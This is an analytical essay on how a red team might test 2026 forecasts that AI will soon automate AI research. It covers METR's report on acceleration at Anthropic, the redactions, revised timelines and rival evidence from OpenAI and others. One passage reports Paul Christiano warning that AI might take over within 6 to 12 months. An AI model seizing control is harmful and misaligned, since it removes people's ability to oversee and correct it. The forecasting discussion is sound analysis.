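METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying many more ideas now that AI could implement in hours what used to take a day or two, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model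 training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

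Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them as commercially necessary. That may well be true, since a description of what speeds up research would help anyone trying to do the same, but it doesn't help readers judge whether METR was right.

The hidden evidence may not all favour early dates. It includes the analysis of specific bottlenecks, where a reader would look for reasons to expect a slowdown, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR did publish its overall view, held without much confidence, that no significant bottleneck was in sight for the next twelve months. A red team should therefore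 give the hidden evidence some weight, as it would a well-informed opinion, though nobody outside can question it.

### Who revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. In August its most bullish forecaster, Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues reported that all of them now thought an SAR would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo's median had moved at least a year earlier in under three months, and his colleagues had started from later dates. They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. They wrote that METR's report was the biggest single influence among many.

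Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave three days of talks and then told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. An AI takeover, superintelligence and an SAR are different milestones, so averaging these dates would be misleading. The two forecasts also shouldn't be treated as independent, partly because Patel interviewed Christiano.

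Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, also updated his views in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He made a strong update towards AI automating AI research soon, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research then keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. It doesn't count against his preferred version of that worry, in which a shortage of computing power caps the acceleration at several times today's pace. The AI Futures forecast's TED-AI dates depend on continued acceleration as well as on the initial automation of research. Tadepalli's objection, that METR's report contains no evidence about the step from an SAR to TED-AI, also concerns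 this later stage.

#### Cotra's calculation

Cotra published her analysis the day after the report. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She argued in three steps that if AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast.

The rate of AI progress is the sum of growth from training compute and growth from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate. They need to improve 2.5 times as fast if compute previously contributed half as much growth as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

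Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In her simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the acceleration in algorithms. Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore put the required uplift today at about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

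She noted that this was surprisingly close to the speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported from AI. The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Brinsa reports that the 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The 10 depends heavily on the second step. The same acceleration in algorithms requires an uplift of 2.7 to 4.8 times if labour accounts for 70% of research output instead of 50%, and 10 to 39 times if it accounts for 30%, so the calculation could agree with many different poll results.

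#### Should the report have surprised anyone?

Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and was puzzled that so many people changed theirs a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and an earlier analysis of the index had given about 1.7. METR's new figure was 1.9. In a later post, Mowshowitz wrote that people should have made many of these updates months before. He also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

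He is right that going from 1.7 to 1.9 can't by itself justify moving a forecast by a year. But METR added an outsider's judgement that the acceleration was real and that AI was now causing most of it. It is reasonable to trust that judgement more than the word of a company preparing to sell shares. However, Anthropic's redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so the most influential part of the report is the hardest for readers to check.

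### Several extrapolations from a few inputs

Lifland and colleagues supported their new forecast with six methods. Five appear below with their inputs. "Research taste" means skill at choosing experiments worth running, and "labour uplift" means how much AI speeds up the people doing the work.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main input | Uses METR's estimate of the acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress, in a simplified AI Futures Model | Yes |
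| Extend labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reported labour uplift | No |
| Extend automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | No |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The recent acceleration and, for the December date, the self-reported uplift | Yes |
| Filter the AI Futures Model | February 2027 | The full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | Yes |

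The sixth method, a toy model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, and therefore an SAR in 2027, if AI can keep accelerating its own software without more chips. Davidson thinks that condition could go either way, and says he feels less bullish than the AI Futures forecasters seem to be.

If METR overstated the acceleration, three of the five dates in the table would move later. The other two, which don't use METR's estimate, are late 2027 and mid-2028, at the late end of the table. A reader who distrusted METR's number and accepted everything else would still expect an SAR fairly soon, but would have much less reason to say 2027. The forecasters warned that an exponential might be too cautious for labour uplift and that self-reports might be too bullish, so the mid-2028 date could be too late or too early.

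Those two rows aren't independent of the others either. Anthropic drew the automation graph, and METR based its estimate on scores from Anthropic's models. If AI is helping Anthropic more than it helps other companies, or if Anthropic's staff tend to overrate the help they get, the same error affects several rows. METR (2026) had already found a problem of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May. It judged that a survey of staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

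Outside commentary can make the same data look like further support. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended Anthropic's automation data and found research plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying this was "lining up with other methods". Todd's estimate repeats the third row of the table and adds only a second person's reading of the same graph.

The people behind these posts also overlap. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Ryan Greenblatt for help with the modelling. Greenblatt had supplied one of the private estimates behind the August forecast. Jurkovic, who helped build the *AI 2027* timelines model, contributed to METR's November update on public models. This isn't improper in a small field, and comments from rivals often improve a post, but a red team shouldn't treat the posts as independent evidence.

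The agreement between the methods suggests that someone who accepts the inputs will get a date in 2027 or 2028 whether they use a straight line, an exponential or a full simulation. This is still an improvement on *AI 2027*, where the choice of curve could move the date by years. The dispute is now about the inputs, and running more methods on them won't settle it.

### A result the model had nearly ruled out

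Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than a 4% chance to a rate that high by November 2026.

After a surprise of that size, either the model or the measurement must be wrong. The forecasters looked mainly at the model. They listed hypotheses about where it had failed, and said that this analysis was highly preliminary and had led to no strong conclusions. A red team should spend as much effort checking the measurement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7, and thinks a report like METR's would appear 60% of the time if that were true and 10% if it were false. After reading the report, the forecaster should give the acceleration a 20% chance. These numbers are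 invented, and anyone who distrusted the old model should start well above 4%. But a forecaster who keeps using the model must account for how unlikely it made the result.

The filtering method has this problem. The forecasters kept the model, discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate, and got a median SAR date of February 2027 from the few that remained. In those runs, AI usually had unusually good research taste already. In the median case, its taste matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median SAR date moved later, because the runs that met this requirement had slower growth after May than most of the other surviving runs.

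If AI matched a median researcher's taste in September, people who work with it should be able to tell, so a red team can look for signs of it. Some public evidence suggests that it didn't. For example, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. This isn't decisive, because choosing experiments inside a company with good data may be easier than designing an evaluation from scratch, but it concerns the ability that the filtered runs depend on.

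### What an outside red team can still test

The easiest check is the step from METR's estimates to 1.7. If AI causes a share *s* of the acceleration, and progress is *a* times as fast as before, AI alone makes it about 1 + *s*(*a* − 1) times as fast. METR's published figures allow a wide range of answers:

| Overall acceleration | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low figure METR would not find surprising | 1.15 | 1.24 |
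| 1.4, with all developers included | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9, METR's main analysis | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3, the high figure METR would not find surprising | 2.00 | 2.60 |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most of the results in the top two rows fall inside that range, so a reader who preferred the all-developer figure would hardly have been surprised. The bottom row would justify even earlier dates than the AI Futures Project published. A forecast that used this whole range throughout would be wider than one built on 1.7, and a red team can calculate it without private information.

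A red-team review can also replot the data behind a forecast. Two days after the report came out, the LessWrong user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 plot the same AECI scores without METR's trend lines, then with only public models, and then with only the largest model family of each period (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). METR had argued against the idea that progress made a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models and otherwise went on as before. dprkay accepted this but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data quite well. If AI caused 80% of that change in slope, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5. dprkay judged the fit by eye on a handful of points, with no formal test, but the exercise took one person little time and produced a rival explanation with a numerical estimate.

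Much of the case for a lasting change depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue for a one-off jump at Mythos and no lasting change, but the internal scores make that explanation untenable. A red team should therefore ask how Anthropic tested the unreleased models and whether it tested them in the same way as the public ones.

Other public data can show whether the acceleration extends beyond Anthropic. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 would give. To Epoch AI, the cause appeared to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can therefore speed up progress without AI doing any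 more of the research, so a steeper trend isn't enough to identify the cause. Outsiders can also compare Anthropic's internal results with METR's separate update by Kinniment and colleagues, which draws on tests of public models, although the same organisation ran those tests.

The 80% is harder to test, but it can still be tested. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. That leaves hiring and the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, both of which Davidson names as possible alternatives. A red team could estimate from public records how fast each has grown. It could also look at the earlier period, because a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

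Nobody outside METR can reproduce its view of the bottlenecks or its estimates of algorithmic progress. The red team can still ask METR questions it can answer without revealing the evidence, such as what the estimate would have been from the public data alone, or whether any of the redacted findings pointed towards slower progress. If METR doesn't answer, the red team should give two versions of its counter-case, one based on METR's judgement and one based only on the published figures. The gap between their dates shows how much the forecast depends on evidence readers can't see.

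The next public scores will help too. If the recent trend of about 29 points a year in dprkay's charts continues, the best AECI score should rise by about 14 points in six months, compared with about 8 at the earlier rate.

### When the reviewer has the private version

METR published a second document on the same day, and it illustrates what private access can add. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by a factor of less than 2. This factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when research moves at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause.

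METR had read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private version corresponded to progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by writing "roughly two" than "less than two".

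The public sentence was accurate, and a reviewer without the private report would have had no grounds to object to it. But that reviewer could not have known whether it meant 1.2, well below the threshold of 2, or 1.97, just under it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

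METR could publish this comparison because it revealed only a few numbers and a judgement about wording. The acceleration assessment drew a much larger conclusion, and readers could not see most of the support for it. A commissioner whose forecast relies on a company's data should therefore try to get at least one reviewer access to the private version and the right to say whether the public claims match it. The company should agree to this in writing before the review starts, because METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

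## Building the counter-case on separate evidence

Most red teams will never see a company's private report, but they can build a counter-case from public evidence that the forecaster didn't use. A lot of this evidence came out in November 2026. Within three weeks of METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI had released data on how its researchers use AI agents and on how well its models predict text, and Google had begun to release internal data too. Critics used the data on agents to argue that the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates were too early, but the data on text prediction supports early dates.

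### What a counter-case has to contain

A counter-case needs a rival probability distribution, with at least a 10%, a 50% and a 90% date. The red team should also say which of the forecast's premises it rejects, give evidence the forecaster didn't use, and state what observation would refute the counter-case.

Naming the disputed premise shows which number in a forecast should change. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and a 50% chance to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. This implies about a 71% chance that an SAR arriving in 2027 would lead to TED-AI by the end of that year. A critic who doubts only this step might put it at 20%, which lowers the chance of TED-AI before 2028 to 14% and leaves the SAR forecast at 70%. A critic who thinks AI is speeding up research less than the forecaster believes has to lower the 70% instead.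 Both critics could say that superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, but they would need different evidence.

Stating what observation would refute the counter-case lets readers tell when the critics have turned out to be wrong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, and that there were no signs of acceleration yet. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had already dated a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and METR's report followed in November. Naam admitted that he could be wrong, but he did not specify what rate of progress would count as acceleration, so readers cannot now check whether he was.

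### How much faster does AI make researchers?

Tadepalli had written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings before he turned against the 2027 forecast on 22 November. He denies two of its premises. The first is that faster AI research is evidence about the step from an SAR to TED-AI. He needs no data for this objection, because he is pointing out a gap in the forecasters' evidence. Accepting it would lower the 71% in the example above. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear success criteria will slow that step, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate.

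The second is that AI's help to researchers explains most of the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them 12 times faster, and Tadepalli's explainer used a more cautious 7. He now thinks even 7 is implausible, because it would mean Anthropic should be willing to give up an unrealistic amount to keep its AI.

Making every researcher twice as fast helps more than doubling their number, since a bigger team duplicates work and spends more time coordinating. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which making everyone *s* times as fast is worth having *s*² times as many people. A speed-up of 7 is then worth 49 times the staff, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. By a similar calculation, it should also prefer losing 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments to losing that AI. He suspects that Anthropic's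 researchers would reject both statements.

OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question for *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), 101 people answered, and the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Tadepalli adds that the alternative to those agents was GPT-5.2, OpenAI's December 2025 model, and that the median answer for computing power was 30%. Giving up 40% of a team leaves 60%, so frontier AI is worth 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the headcount. The square root of 1.67 is 1.29, which gives his estimate of about 1.3. The answer about computing power leads to nearly the same number.

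The exact rule matters little, since the answer would be only 1.67 even if extra people were worth as much as extra speed. The baseline matters more, because respondents compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 2. For the total to reach 7, GPT-5.2 would need to have made them more than 5 times as fast, far above the 1.04 to 1.2 times that METR found for programmers.

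The survey asks about a hypothetical trade, it covers a different company, and people may refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. It is also a self-report, like the polls it is supposed to correct. But a question about a trade makes people think about all their work, not just their best day, as they might when asked for a multiplier. Tadepalli wrote his explainer in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, which is a speed-up of 5 for that one burst of work only.

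#### What else could have sped Anthropic up

Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt to convert these speed-ups into overall progress. A speed-up of 7 makes AI progress about 1.6 times as fast, and a speed-up of 1.3 makes it 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the true effect to be larger than that, but not by much. If he is right, most of METR's 1.9 needs another explanation.

His candidate is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.11 gives about 1.4. That matches METR's estimate with all developers included but is well short of the main estimate of 1.9, so if 1.9 is right, a large part of the acceleration is still unexplained.

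Tadepalli argues on economic grounds that experimental compute grew unusually fast, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some support. In September, it reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter and noted that the company's available compute had also grown significantly. But if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still partly responsible for the speed-up. A forecast depends on whether the speed-up can continue, and adding chips requires continued spending, whereas the research itself produces better AI.

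Tadepalli expects experimental compute and AI's help to matter about equally. If so, AI's help alone makes progress about 1.45 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 times that the AI Futures forecasters inferred. His arguments alone don't produce a date, but a red team could run the AI Futures Model with 1.45 and report the resulting dates.

Anthropic could easily test both of his claims by disclosing how fast its experimental compute has grown and asking its staff OpenAI's question. Under the same rule, a median answer of 90% of headcount would imply a speed-up of about 3x, and 98% would imply 7x.

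#### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

Other companies provide a rough check. Tadepalli had dismissed Google DeepMind as a competitor, but its newest public models have caught up, and its research automation results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. He argues that DeepMind shouldn't have been able to catch up if AI's help decided who led the field. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reasons similarly about OpenAI, whose models are not far behind Anthropic's. If AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI. But experiments per researcher at OpenAI had almost levelled off, even though researchers' use of coding agents had grown about 900% since July.

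These comparisons are the most independent part of the case for later dates, because they use neither Anthropic's data nor METR's. They are also the least conclusive, because researchers who run the same number of experiments may be choosing better ones, and DeepMind could have caught up for many reasons.

The rest of Tadepalli's case shares more evidence with the argument it criticises. He accepts METR's measurement of the acceleration and disputes only its cause. He also relies on Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her calculation and supplied an estimate for the August forecast. If Greenblatt's model underweights researchers' labour, then the 1.6 and the 1.1 are too low, and AI's help explains more of the acceleration than Tadepalli allows.

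### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attacks the premise that AI does as well on real research as its benchmark results imply. OpenAI and Google have both released data on how their agents handle tasks from their own staff. Naam converted the data into time horizons at 80% success, and found that horizons derived from benchmarks or from *AI 2027* were many times longer:

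| Horizon compared with the internal data | Times OpenAI's | Times Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the best index score on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies that the internal horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

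A reader can check the OpenAI figure roughly. The Rundown AI gives the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without anyone stepping in. The lower half of the table comes from fitting METR's usual curve to those shares, treating the tasks in each group as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
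| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his number looks sound. His claim that the horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast also holds at 80%, but not at 50%. The five-month doubling time at 50% is shorter than METR's long-run seven months, though longer than the three to four months that *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites for the period since 2024. Agents have become much better at long tasks but are still unreliable on short ones.

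Both horizons are rough estimates because they come from two broad groups of tasks, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than any task in either group. The tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved, or they may have started handing over harder tasks, which would lower it.

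#### Three objections to the ratios

One of three objections Naam lists in an addendum is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. The index has no unit of time, so it has to be converted into hours, and the 26.7 hours in the last row of his table exceeds the 16 hours METR considers its tasks able to measure. A comparison that avoids the conversion gives a smaller gap. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. OpenAI's agents reached about the same horizon on real work in October 2026, 14 months later.

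Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the data. This could explain part of the last row, which uses the best model from any company. It can't explain the first row, which compares each company's results with its own models' scores and still shows ratios of 33 and 41. It's hard to tell whether Anthropic's agents do better on real work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but as The Rundown AI points out, leading a task under human supervision differs from OpenAI's measure of success. Naam blames Anthropic for not releasing comparable data.

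The third objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things no one could do. If a fifth of requests are like that, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them. In the October figures, if 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 33 minutes instead of 16. It would be 1.3 hours if 30% were impossible and 4.5 hours if half were. Impossible tasks could therefore plausibly account for a factor of two to five, but they could account for most of a 33-fold gap only if about half of what researchers delegate can't be done.

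#### How much of the forecast this reaches

The internal data are new evidence, but Naam needs METR's scale and Epoch AI's index to express the gap. The two sides of his ratio also measure human task times differently. METR relies mostly on contractors' times, while OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a human and uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded. If METR's times are too long, as METR suspects, or OpenAI's are too short, the gap looks larger than it is.

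A forecaster may also have already allowed for the gap. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each, or almost three years at seven. Forecasters should add that delay if they thought a horizon of one month on real work would be enough for full coding automation and assumed that METR's tasks were equivalent to real work. They shouldn't add it again if they required a horizon of many years on METR's tasks because real work is messier. The AI Futures Project's November dates rest mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up research, so correcting time horizons changes them less than it would have changed the forecasts of 2025.

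To refute Naam, the companies would have to report an 80% horizon on staff tasks that grows as fast as the benchmark trend. OpenAI's horizon should pass 40 minutes within seven months of October 2026 if it doubles every five months, but would still be about 20 minutes at the recent pace.

### A case for earlier dates

Three days after Grendel1209 posted about the lack of visible acceleration at OpenAI, the company disclosed evidence of one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by pretraining loss, and gave OpenAI's own figures. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. For a test text of *N* tokens,

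loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": the model sees the first three words, and *p* is the probability it gives to the fourth. The better the predictions, the lower the loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

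OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across these three models, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%.

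Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, when standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The choice of rate makes a large difference to how soon OpenAI gets from 0.76 to the levels it considers transformative:

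| Rate at which the loss falls | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, as before February 2026 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| About 0.05 a year, the average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model | 14 months | 19 months |
| 0.156 a year, as since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |

This evidence is separate in most important respects, since it comes from a different company and doesn't rely on METR's tasks, the Epoch Capabilities Index or self-reported productivity. A red team arguing for early dates could use it against the common sceptical premise that the acceleration is limited to Anthropic or to its benchmark scores. There is more overlap among the analysts than in the data, because Cotra had also argued from METR's Anthropic report that AI was dramatically speeding up research.

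#### Why the loss may have fallen so fast

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less exciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used computing power that had been waiting for a bigger training run. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation to beat.

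The older figures fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little. Much of the 7.1 therefore reflects how little OpenAI's pretraining improved in those years. The average over the whole period is a better guide for anyone who believes in a catch-up, and by that average the loss still reaches 0.70 in little more than a year.

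There is some evidence that AI contributed. The Rundown AI reports that staff whom OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. This evidence comes from people inside the company, and it doesn't explain the first drop in early 2026.

The measurements have problems too. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for this. If the newer tokens hold more text, each is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they are. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the change of pace. The test sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A model trained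 on a larger share of code would also predict OpenAI's code better without being better at everything else. Raschka would like the losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI found better methods or just used more compute.

Even a perfect record of losses wouldn't be enough to predict when an SAR will arrive. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The early case therefore also depends on a judgement that research ability will arrive at a loss somewhere around 0.70, and OpenAI's chief scientist is the main person offering such a judgement. The record is more useful for testing whether the acceleration lasts. From 0.76 in September 2026, the loss would fall to about 0.64 by June 2027 at the recent rate, but only to about 0.72 at the long-run average rate. A result near 0.72 would be strong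 evidence against the early case.

### Automating research is only part of the forecast

Faster pretraining could bring an SAR forward without bringing TED-AI close behind it. The gap between them depends on whether automated research keeps accelerating, which Davidson treats as a separate question from how soon the automation comes. He analyses it as a feedback loop with three stages, and METR's report changed his view of each by a different amount:

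| Stage of the loop | What he took from recent progress | His new view |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | A moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more research overall | Progress roughly doubled without a shortage of chips holding it back | Stronger, but chips could still become the limit |
| More research produces better AI | Some progress came because advances had become easier to find | A little stronger |

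Progress accelerates only if a gain in AI capability produces a larger gain after passing through all three stages. Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible, while Naam estimated that the loop has a fifth to a tenth of the strength it would need. Since they disagree about the same quantity, a red team could ask them which stage accounts for the difference. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith (2026), summarises a further argument against a strong loop. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

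Davidson's analysis also creates a difficulty for Tadepalli. Progress has sped up, so anyone who thinks AI supplied little of the extra labour has to find the cause at another stage. If the cause is that the same research effort now produces more progress, automated researchers would benefit too, making an intelligence explosion more likely. Tadepalli can avoid this conclusion if Anthropic's experimental compute grew fast enough to explain the speed-up, so the missing figure for its growth matters more than it first seems.

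Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a self-accelerating loop. If an SAR arrives at the end of 2027, and the remaining work to TED-AI would take eight years at the present pace, TED-AI would arrive between mid-2030 and the end of 2031. A forecaster can therefore be right about an SAR and several years too early about TED-AI, so a counter-case should give separate dates for the two.

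#### Would an AI researcher learn everything else?

How long the remaining work takes depends partly on whether AI has to wait for data from other fields. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI researchers can make most of the necessary data improvements themselves. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. An AI researcher could do both without being an expert in law or medicine.

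Patel also argues that advances in AI tend to spread to other uses. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models proved useful in many other fields.

This replies directly to Tadepalli's first objection and draws on evidence that METR's report didn't contain. But the comparison covers pretraining on public text, and better filtering can't recover the many things a good employee knows that were never in that text. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. If the next models improve at open-ended jobs like editing as quickly as they improve at mathematics, that would support his side of the argument. If the difference keeps growing, that would strengthen the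 case for a long gap between an SAR and TED-AI.

### Fast progress, slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of what the forecasters believe. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. But they think the pace of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. Williams, who counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, thinks the best arguments of this kind concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

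Their main claim doesn't conflict with an SAR in 2027, because an SAR could exist inside one company before anyone else had changed how they work. It hardly conflicts with TED-AI either, because that milestone depends on which jobs AI could automate, not on whether employers have automated them. A red team that cited slow adoption as a reason to move either date would be confusing adoption with capability.

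They do make one claim about capability that bears on TED-AI, that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers from its performance on open-ended ones. This resembles Naam's argument about real work and the bottleneck that Tadepalli finds plausible, so a red team should check whether all three rest on the same evidence before treating them as separate reasons for a later date.

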